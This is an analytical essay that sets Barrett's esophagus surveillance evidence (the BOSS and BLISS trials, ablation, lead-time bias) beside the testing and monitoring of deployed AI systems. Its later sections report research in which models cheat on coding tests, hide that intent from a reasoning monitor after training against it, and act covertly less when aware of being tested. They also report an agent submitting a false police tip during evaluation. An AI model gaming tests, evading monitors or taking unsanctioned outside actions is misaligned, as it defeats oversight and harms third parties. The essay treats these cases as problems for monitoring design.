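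The component trigger covers changes to the software around the model. Many changes happen there, but most existing duties apply to the model itself. This trigger is also the easiest to enforce, because whether a company changed a filter is a yes-or-no question.

The capability and drift triggers are circular because a company can discover that behaviour has moved beyond the threshold only by testing it, so something else has to prompt the test. A component change could do that, but under the proposal it leads only to disclosure. Monitoring would catch more if every change to a component or to the model's weights also started at least a short test.

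Abraham and Bucknall describe their thresholds as illustrative. They acknowledge that companies may tune their models to the test prompts while behaviour drifts on other prompts, and suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving qualified outsiders private ones. Six of the nine companies they studied have terms of service that restrict outside benchmarking or could plausibly do so. They therefore recommend legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or public oversight.

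### Combining a calendar with triggers

The most promising rule is to test at every known change and also at set intervals. Scheduled tests are needed because changes in use, connected data or servers can make a system worse even if its developer changes nothing. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, add that a deployed assistant has to change on several timescales. It may need to remember a user's preference tomorrow and follow a new policy next week, while keeping abilities that were checked last month. They recommend repeating old tests across updates to make sure the assistant keeps those abilities.

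The two parts complement each other. Suppose, for example, that a system develops 100 faults over several years. Updates cause 90 of them, which do harm after three days on average. The other 10 come from slow changes in use and have a detectable phase of one year on average. As before, each test finds 80% of the faults present, and misses are independent from one test to the next.

| Testing rule | Faults caught before harm, out of 100 |
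|---|---|
| Every 90 days | 11 |
| At every update | 72 |
| At every update and every 90 days | 81 |
| The same, but the tester does not know about a third of the updates | 58 |
| As above, with weekly tests instead of 90-day ones | 71 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever most faults come from updates and act quickly. Tests triggered by updates catch most of the faults, and scheduled tests catch the slow ones. An outside tester gains more from learning about every update than from moving from quarterly to weekly tests.

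The best calendar interval depends on the damage a fault does while it remains unnoticed. Suppose a test costs *c*, faults that no update explains arise λ times a year, and each does *h* of damage a day until someone finds it. If the test always works, a fault lasts for half an interval on average. With *T* in days, the yearly cost of tests and damage is 365*c*/*T* + λ*hT*/2, which is lowest when

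*T* = √(730*c*/(λ*h*))

If a test costs $5,000 and a system has two faults a year, each doing $1,000 of damage a day, the best interval between tests is about 43 days. If each fault does $100,000 of damage a day, the best interval is about four days. A single interval for all AI systems would therefore make little sense, though a hundredfold increase in damage justifies only ten times as many tests.

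One objection to the combined rule is that a large company may change some part of its system every day, and a full evaluation each time would be slow and expensive. Frequent tests also produce false alarms. If an update has to pass 20 independent tests and each wrongly fails a harmless update 5% of the time, 64% of harmless updates will fail at least one. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to ignore alarms, or may delay an update that fixes a dangerous fault.

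A company can limit these costs with a short test for small changes and a full one for large changes. But companies can misjudge which changes are small, as OpenAI did when it expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle. Companies also have a commercial reason to call a change minor, or to split a large change into several small ones. A firm rule would help, such as requiring the full test after any change to the weights, or once ten smaller changes have been made since the last full test. Testers should use a fixed baseline here, as they should when comparing successive models.

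The 90-day calendar test should use new questions, longer conversations and a sample of real use, because if it repeats the questions from the update test, it will miss the same faults. It could still miss a fault that nobody had thought to look for, so users also need an easy way to report problems, and the company needs to examine the system the same day if complaints rise suddenly.

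## Acting on findings, and whether surveillance improves outcomes

Examining patients at the right time helps them only if doctors can do more about an early problem than a late one. Randomised trials suggest that treating dysplasia early prevents cancers. But the one randomised trial of a whole surveillance programme found no reduction in deaths.

### Treating dysplasia

Doctors begin treatment by cutting out any visible lesion, and the tissue they remove also shows how deep the disease goes. The *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) guidance on monitoring* therefore recommends removing a suspected early cancer to find out its stage, without a CT scan first. If the cancer has grown into the second layer of the esophagus wall and is likely to progress, NICE recommends surgery to remove the esophagus, provided the patient is fit enough.

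Doctors then destroy the remaining Barrett's tissue, usually by radiofrequency ablation, because another cancer could start there. They press electrodes against the lining and burn off a thin surface layer, often over several sessions. *Screening for Barrett’s esophagus and esophageal adenocarcinoma* reports that removal followed by ablation clears dysplasia in close to 90% of patients.

The review *Outcomes of Radiofrequency Ablation for Dysplastic Barrett's Esophagus* describes two randomised trials that compared ablation with surveillance alone. The table lists the figure for ablation first.

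| | AIM Dysplasia trial | Phoa and colleagues (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 127 with low- or high-grade dysplasia | 136 with confirmed low-grade dysplasia |
| Comparison | A sham procedure | Surveillance alone |
| Barrett's tissue cleared | 77.4% v 2.3% | 88.2% v 0% |
| Developed cancer | 1.2% v 9.3% | 1.5% v 8.8% |

The ASCO Post reports that in the trial by Phoa and colleagues, doctors had to treat 13.6 patients with ablation to prevent one cancer, and four to prevent one case of high-grade dysplasia or cancer. But the cancer result depends on only seven patients who developed cancer, six under surveillance and one after ablation. A Canadian review, *Screening for esophageal adenocarcinoma and precancerous conditions (dysplasia and Barrett's esophagus)*, rates that evidence as very low certainty. Both trials were far too small to show whether ablation saves lives.

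Ablation caused complications in 19.1% of the patients Phoa and colleagues treated, most commonly a narrowing of the esophagus that doctors had to stretch open. Treating 100 such patients would prevent about seven cancers and cause complications in about 19.

The balance of benefit and harm is much worse if the diagnosis is wrong. In the group of 147 patients described earlier, experts downgraded 85% of the low-grade diagnoses. If a hospital ablated 100 patients based on the first pathologist's diagnosis alone, only about 15 might have confirmed dysplasia. Ablation would prevent about one cancer, and about 19 patients would have complications. NICE therefore recommends ablation for low-grade dysplasia only if biopsies from two separate endoscopies show it and two specialist pathologists agree.

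American researchers still consider it an open question whether to treat low-grade dysplasia or continue surveillance. Penn Medicine's *UPCC 15223 A Multicenter Randomized Controlled Trial of SURVeillance vs. ENdoscopic Therapy* describes a trial that compares the two approaches in 680 people with the condition.

Early treatment is also cheaper. *Cost-Effectiveness of Regular Surveillance Versus Endoscopy at Need* (Deidda, Old and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the first year of treatment at about $11,000 for high-grade dysplasia and $41,000 for a cancer still confined to the esophagus.

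### How an earlier diagnosis inflates survival

Patients whose cancers doctors find at a scheduled visit live longer after diagnosis than patients diagnosed in other ways. We would expect this if early treatment works, but it would happen even if treatment were useless, because earlier detection lengthens the time between diagnosis and death (lead-time bias).

Suppose 100 people are diagnosed with esophageal cancer when symptoms begin, and half of those still alive die each year. After one year 50 are alive, and after two years 25 are. Now suppose a test finds all 100 cancers a year before symptoms begin, but treatment makes no difference. Nobody dies of the cancer during the extra year, so 50 patients are alive two years after diagnosis. Two-year survival has risen from 25% to 50%, although every patient dies on the same day as before.

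The invented figures are close to real ones. *Impact of Barrett oesophagus diagnoses and endoscopies on oesophageal cancer survival* followed 7,503 British patients with esophageal cancer. Two-year relative survival was 48.0% among those who already had a Barrett's diagnosis and 25.2% among the rest. A one-year lead time for every Barrett's patient could produce almost all of that gap.

The researchers tried to correct for this by assuming that surveillance had found half of the cancers in the Barrett's patients and giving those patients random lead times. Even when they assumed that cancers are detectable for an average of five years before symptoms, a difference of 20 percentage points remained. The correction is uncertain because they did not know which cancers surveillance had found.

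They also found that Barrett's patients with fewer than two endoscopies before their cancer diagnosis did just as well, with two-year survival of 50.0%. This result is harder to reconcile with a large benefit from surveillance, and it means repeated examinations can't be the full explanation. People with a Barrett's diagnosis may report new symptoms sooner, or differ from other patients in ways that were not recorded.

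### The observational evidence

The main evidence for surveillance before 2025 was a meta-analysis by Codipilly and colleagues. Wani and colleagues report that it found 25% lower all-cause mortality with surveillance (hazard ratio 0.75, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.94). When Codipilly and colleagues adjusted for lead time, the reduction shrank to 15%. The studies did not adjust for length bias, the tendency of scheduled visits to find slow-growing cancers.

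The meta-analysis also found 40% fewer deaths from esophageal adenocarcinoma, which the American guideline reports as 231 fewer deaths per 1,000 people. A 40% reduction can save 231 people per 1,000 only if about 578 per 1,000 would otherwise die of the cancer, which is far above the risk for people with Barrett's esophagus. The largest study in the analysis compared 209 patients whose cancers were found during surveillance with 215 whose cancers were found in other ways. The figure of 231 therefore applies to people who already have cancer, and the benefit would be much smaller for the 62-year-old with clean biopsies.

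A case-control study by Doug Corley's group found no benefit from surveillance. The researchers checked whether patients who had died of esophageal adenocarcinoma had undergone fewer endoscopies than similar patients who had not died of it. Biswas, Quante and colleagues (2018), in *The metaplastic mosaic of Barrett's oesophagus*, report that the two groups were equally likely to have been under surveillance.

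This design largely avoids lead-time bias, because it counts deaths rather than years since diagnosis. But doctors may examine high-risk patients more often, which would make endoscopy look less protective than it is. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that the study could not control for many such differences.

### The BOSS trial

Random assignment removes most of these problems, because the groups start out similar and researchers can count deaths in both from the same day. *Barrett’s Oesophagus Surveillance Versus Endoscopy at Need Study (BOSS)* (Old, Jankowski and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that recruited 3,453 patients at 109 British centres between 2009 and 2011. The trial offered 1,733 of them an endoscopy every two years and 1,719 an endoscopy only when needed.

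The patients had been diagnosed with Barrett's within the previous two years and did not have high-grade dysplasia. *Surveillance Endoscopy in Barrett's Esophagus* (Zhou, 2025) reports that their mean age was 63, 71% were men, and 56% had a long segment of Barrett's. The 62-year-old would have been a typical participant. In both groups, doctors offered an endoscopy to anyone with difficulty swallowing, unexplained weight loss, iron-deficiency anaemia, recurrent vomiting or worsening symptoms.

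Median follow-up was 12.8 years. The dysplasia counts in this table come from Deidda and colleagues, who worked on the same trial. The counts group patients by the worst grade found.

| | Every two years | At need | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 333 (19.2%) | 356 (20.7%) | 0.95 (0.82–1.10) |
| Deaths from any cancer | 108 | 106 | 1.01 (0.77–1.33) |
| Deaths from esophageal cancer | 22 | 19 | Not given |
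| Esophageal adenocarcinomas diagnosed | 40 | 31 | 1.32 (0.82–2.11) |
| Low-grade dysplasia | 114 | 48 | Not given |
| High-grade dysplasia | 47 | 19 | Not given |
| Patients with serious adverse events | 8 | 7 | Not given |

Surveillance more than doubled the number of patients in whom doctors found high-grade dysplasia, which they can treat. But it did not reduce the number of cancers, and the cancers were at similar stages in the two groups.

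The surveillance group had 40 diagnosed cancers against 31 in the at-need group, probably because surveillance detected cancers that would otherwise have been missed. Near the end of the trial, the safety committee recommended a final endoscopy for patients in the at-need group. Doctors performed 448 and found eight more cancers, according to GI & Hepatology News' *Endoscopic Surveillance for Barrett’s Esophagus*. These would bring the at-need total to 39, but the researchers left them out of the main analysis.

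### Whether the trial could have found a benefit

The trial was too small to measure a realistic effect on overall deaths. Its planners chose a sample size of about 3,400 to detect a hazard ratio of 1.3 without surveillance, or 23% fewer deaths with it. Esophageal cancer caused 19 of the 356 deaths in the at-need group. If surveillance had prevented all 19 and changed nothing else, deaths in that group would have fallen by only 5%.

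The number of deaths a trial needs for an 80% chance of detecting a given hazard ratio (HR) is roughly

deaths ≈ 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

Detecting a hazard ratio of 0.95 would take about 12,000 deaths, and BOSS had 689. With the same death rate and length of follow-up, a trial would need about 60,000 people to show that even a perfect surveillance programme lowers overall mortality. The surveillance group in BOSS had slightly more deaths from esophageal cancer, so the ratio of 0.95 that Old and colleagues observed is not evidence of such a programme.

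Wani and colleagues make a similar point with different numbers. They assume that 0.6% of patients develop cancer each year, that 79% of those die of it within five years, and that surveillance prevents 40% of those deaths. This gives a benefit of 0.19 percentage points a year and an expected hazard ratio of about 0.88, which is within the trial's confidence interval.

But the cancer rate in BOSS was only 0.23% a year. At that rate, the same calculation gives a benefit of about 0.07 percentage points a year, or seven deaths prevented per 1,000 patients over ten years. The critics are therefore right that BOSS could have missed a benefit, but its data suggest that the benefit is smaller than the American guideline assumes.

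Deaths from esophageal cancer are a more direct measure. A rough calculation from the counts of 22 and 19 gives a ratio of 1.15, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 2.1. That interval runs from about a 40% reduction in deaths to about a doubling.

### Other objections, and the replies

Critics also object that the two groups received similar care. In the at-need group, 59% of patients had at least one endoscopy, and the median time between endoscopies was 25.7 months, compared with 24.8 in the surveillance group. Zhou, also a lead author of the American guideline, thinks this probably hid some of the benefit of surveillance. Deidda and colleagues concede that the overlap would have reduced any difference between the groups' results.

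The similar intervals exaggerate the overlap between the groups, however, because only patients who had at least two endoscopies have an interval to measure. The surveillance group had 6,124 endoscopies and the at-need group had 2,424. According to The Hospitalist, the means were 3.5 and 1.4 per patient, and 41% of the at-need patients had none.

The surveillance group also had fewer endoscopies than scheduled. A patient who attended every two years for ten years would have had five. MDedge's *‘At-Need’ Endoscopy Equal to Standard Surveillance in Barrett’s Patients* reports that 25% of the surveillance group and 9% of the at-need group left the trial's schedule and returned to ordinary care, though researchers could still follow their outcomes.

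BOSS is weak evidence about how surveillance compares with no endoscopy at all. It is better evidence about the choice most health services face, between examining everyone on a schedule and examining only people who develop symptoms.

Another objection is that about a quarter of the patients had no intestinal-type cells in their biopsies, so American doctors would not have diagnosed them with Barrett's esophagus. Such patients probably have a lower risk of cancer, which would reduce any benefit from surveillance. But GI & Hepatology News reports that the cancer rate of 0.23% a year was in line with large population studies, so the group as a whole did not have an unusually low risk.

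The quality of the endoscopies is harder to judge. The trial began before many centres used modern imaging, and Zhou notes that the trial provided no data on whether endoscopists followed the biopsy protocol. About a third of the cancers in each group had already grown into the muscle of the esophagus, which suggests that endoscopists may have missed some at earlier visits. Moral-Villarejo and Ortiz-Fernandez-Sordo report that many readers blame how hospitals carried out surveillance during the trial rather than surveillance itself.

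This is plausible, given how much more dysplasia endoscopists found on the dedicated lists in the British comparison described earlier. But nobody has shown in a randomised trial that better endoscopy saves lives, and patients at ordinary hospitals typically don't get it.

*Endoscopic Surveillance for Nondysplastic Barrett's Esophagus* (van Munster, Bergman and Inadomi, 2025) argues, in a passage quoted by the blog gutsandgrowth, that guidelines had relied on observational studies prone to bias, and that the first randomised trial "provides no evidence that routine surveillance improves survival". Inadomi also co-wrote the American guideline that still suggests surveillance, so the disagreement is partly about what to do when the evidence is weak.

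### Costs and harms

Deidda and colleagues used the trial's data to assess whether surveillance is good value. They measured benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where a year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poor health as less. Because ablation might prevent cancers after the trial ended, they also modelled another ten years.

Surveillance cost $5,309 per patient and at-need endoscopy cost $3,182. The surveillance group gained 0.018 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) per patient, equivalent to about six and a half days in full health. The extra cost was $115,563 per QALY gained, ranging from $94,513 to $146,272 depending on how much undiagnosed high-grade dysplasia the at-need group had. NICE has traditionally regarded £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY as good value.

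Wani and colleagues object that the model assumed finding cancers earlier would not reduce deaths. It also did not account for the overlap between the groups. Earlier analyses had found surveillance cost-effective, but they relied on the observational studies that BOSS was meant to check.

The physical harms of endoscopy are small. Wani and colleagues cite a Korean study of 387,647 patients in which 7.9 per 10,000 bled and 0.4 per 10,000 had a perforation within 30 days. In an American study of more than seven million procedures, 30 per 10,000 people had an infection within a week, though endoscopy may not have caused all of them. The stronger arguments against surveillance are therefore that it uses money and endoscopists' time and puts patients through repeated procedures with little prospect of benefit.

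### Policy since the trial

The American guideline still suggests surveillance for patients without dysplasia. Its panel considered the benefits small to moderate and the harms trivial, but made the recommendation conditional because the evidence was of low certainty. HealthDay's *Recommendations Issued for Surveillance of Barrett Esophagus* (2025) confirms that the final version kept this advice. BOSS has somewhat influenced advice for older patients. Audrey Calderwood, who led a 2026 American update on when to stop surveillance, told GI & Hepatology News that stopping may be reasonable at 75 for patients without dysplasia.

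The Netherlands took the opposite course in October 2025 and stopped recommending routine surveillance for low-risk patients. *"Less-is-more in Barrett-surveillance" Care Evaluation of Barrett's Patients With Low-Risk*, on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes the BLISS study, in which Dutch researchers are tracking the consequences. They plan to follow about 3,156 people aged 55 to 75 for at least ten years. Participants must have a Barrett's segment shorter than five centimetres, no recent dysplasia and no close relative with the cancer. They must also have had at least one high-quality endoscopy, so the Dutch approach replaces repeated examinations with one good one.

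BLISS counts cancers too advanced to cure through an endoscope and deaths from esophageal adenocarcinoma. These are good outcomes to measure because finding a harmless or easily treated cancer sooner will not change the result. A safety board reviews the outcomes every year and can stop the study under rules fixed in advance. The main weakness is that no comparable group remains under surveillance, so the researchers will have to compare the cancer rate with the rate they would have expected.

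Britain is between the two. On 1 May 2026, NICE announced in *May 2026 exceptional surveillance of Barrett's oesophagus and stage 1 oesophageal adenocarcinoma* (2026) that it would update its advice, "with the potential for less use of an invasive procedure". NICE has not yet said which patients would have fewer endoscopies.

For now, the 62-year-old would stay under surveillance in all three countries. In the Netherlands, he could stop if his segment were four centimetres long instead of five. In Britain, doctors may soon offer him fewer endoscopies.

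### Remedies for AI systems

AI companies can respond to a finding much faster than doctors can. The companies' main options are to restrict what the system can do, restore an earlier version, retrain the model or withdraw it.

| Remedy | Typical speed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction (a new system prompt or filter, or fewer tools) | Hours | May suppress the problem without fixing its cause |
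| Rollback to an earlier snapshot | Hours to days | Needs a sound earlier version |
| Retraining | Days to months | May introduce a new fault or hide the old one |
| Withdrawal | Hours if urgent | Users lose the service, and copies may remain in use |

OpenAI used two of these remedies after a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users. It first changed the system prompt and then rolled back the update, which took about 24 hours. A course of ablation can take months. Retraining is closer to medical treatment because it changes the model itself and the company must then check whether it worked.

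A rollback helps only if the fault is in the part that the company restores. The faults Anthropic had in 2025 were in the software that ran its models, so restoring older weights would not have fixed them. If a faulty model has written misleading notes into users' memories, the restored model may read those notes and repeat the mistakes. If a trait has worsened gradually over ten releases, the previous release will have almost as much of it as the current one.

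A rollback also cannot undo what the system has already done. It cannot recall an email or private information that someone has read, and a person who stopped taking medication on a chatbot's advice may already be ill. Code with a security flaw stays in a customer's product until someone finds the flaw. A company that has published a model's weights cannot roll back the copies other people have downloaded.

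Finding a fault early therefore matters mainly because it limits the number of people harmed. Suppose a fault harms 200 people a day and a rollback takes one day. The fault will harm about 800 people if the company finds it after three days, and about 18,200 if the company finds it after 90. In that sense, many AI faults meet the fifth condition for surveillance, that a remedy works better early, even though the rollback itself gets no harder with time.

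### Removing the sign and leaving the fault

If a developer retrains a model by penalising it whenever a monitor detects bad behaviour, the model can learn either to behave better or to become harder to catch. Doctors have a similar concern after ablation, because Barrett's glands sometimes survive under the new lining, hidden from the camera.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated the problem in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025). They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks, and it learned to cheat by making the tests pass without solving them. It often wrote its plan to cheat in its reasoning. A weaker model that read this reasoning caught far more of the cheating than one that saw only the actions.

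The researchers then penalised the model during training whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. A little of this training helped. With more of it, the model still cheated at a significant rate but stopped writing down its intention to cheat, which made the monitor much less useful.

Drori and colleagues found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (November 2025) that training can make a model's reasoning less revealing even when developers take the precaution of penalising only the final output. A model that learns to write harmless-looking answers may start to write harmless-looking reasoning too. Such reasoning may also tend to lead to harmless-looking answers, so training reinforces both. They proposed training changes that reduced the problem.

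Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested, and their experiments showed that awareness of being tested reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, and nobody knows how much.

Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times in a large set of tests and a monitor catches 80 of those cases. After training against the monitor, the model misbehaves 40 times and the monitor catches four. The developer sees misbehavior fall by 95%, when it actually fell by 60%. The training did some good, but the monitor now catches 10% of cases instead of 80%, and the developer has too much confidence in the model.

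Developers can keep some tests out of training to reduce the risk that a model learns to evade its monitor. If the monitor used in training shows a large improvement and a separate test does not, the model has probably learned to evade the monitor. But if a developer keeps retraining until results on the separate test also look good, that test gradually becomes part of the training. New tests and samples of real use are therefore most valuable just after a repair.

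### Waiting for complaints

The AI equivalent of the at-need group in BOSS is incident reporting, in which a company investigates when someone notices harm. This can work quickly, as when OpenAI judged the GPT-4o update unacceptable within days, partly because its effects were obvious to users.

Monitoring worked badly in the case of Claude Haiku 4.5. In July 2026, the model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October, along with other unintended actions that Claude models had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

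The tip had been marked as spam, which probably limited the harm but also left the police with little reason to complain. In BOSS, patients with symptoms had a strong motive to report them and a doctor to report them to. Here the model acted for one organisation and affected another, which did not know that an AI system had written the message.

A test every 90 days would not necessarily have been better, because it might have missed such a rare action, and the average wait for the next test would have been 45 days anyway. A daily automated check of every form and message the agent sent to outside websites would have been more useful, because the false tip was in the record of its actions. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

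Waiting for symptoms might be acceptable under conditions like those in BOSS, where doctors told patients which symptoms mattered and offered an endoscopy when those symptoms appeared. An AI company could likewise publish a list of warning signs, give people who are not its customers a way to report them, and promise to examine the system within a day. This would not help with harms that nobody notices, such as a small bias in a hiring system.

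### A fair trial of scheduled monitoring

Nobody has shown that examining AI systems on a schedule reduces harm. A randomised trial could test this, and BOSS offers several lessons for designing one.

Researchers would randomly assign deployments, such as one company's customer-service assistant with its own prompt, tools and memory, to one of two arms. Both arms would have tests at every known update and a good system for reporting incidents, and one would also have a full examination every 90 days. The trial would measure what these scheduled examinations add. A comparison with no testing at all would be more likely to show a benefit, but it would be less useful and hard to justify to the people using the untested systems.

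The outcome should be serious harm to users or other people, not the number of faults found. Scheduled tests will almost certainly find more faults, just as surveillance in BOSS found more dysplasia. The researchers should look equally hard for harm in both arms, for example by having reviewers who do not know the assignments examine random samples of real use. They should also examine every deployment in the same way at the end. In BOSS, the final endoscopies changed the cancer count in only one arm.

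Suppose that 3% of deployments cause serious harm in a year with update tests alone, and that the schedule cuts this to 2%. That is a reduction of a third, about the same as in the invented example of 100 faults in the previous section. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the number of deployments in each arm would be

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

The trial would actually need more deployments than this, because many use the same model and may fail together. If an average of 50 deployments share each model and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.02, the number needed roughly doubles (1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98), to about 7,600 in each arm. The researchers should choose the expected reduction cautiously, since BOSS was designed to detect a much larger effect than surveillance could have had.

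Shared models also cause a problem that BOSS did not have. If a scheduled test finds a dangerous fault in a model, its provider should fix it for everyone, including deployments in the other arm. This would protect people but hide the benefit of scheduled testing. The trial would therefore be best at measuring faults specific to one deployment, such as those in its memory, tools or instructions. To measure faults in the models themselves, researchers would have to randomise whole models or providers, and there are too few of either.

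The results should report false alarms separately. With four examinations a year, 7,600 deployments would have about 30,400 tests. If 5% of these were false alarms, there would be about 1,520, or 20 for each of the 76 deployments spared serious harm. Some would take only an hour of an engineer's time. Others could lead a company to roll back an update that had fixed a security flaw, or to restrict a medical assistant until it stopped giving useful answers. Staff would also read more private conversations. The researchers should record these harms in both arms and weigh them against the harms the schedule prevents.

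Such a trial could produce a result in one or two years, whereas BOSS ran from 2009 to 2024. It would have to be quick, because several of the models in Facchini's audit lasted less than two years. As in BLISS, an independent board should review the results during the trial and be able to stop it early if one arm is clearly causing more harm.
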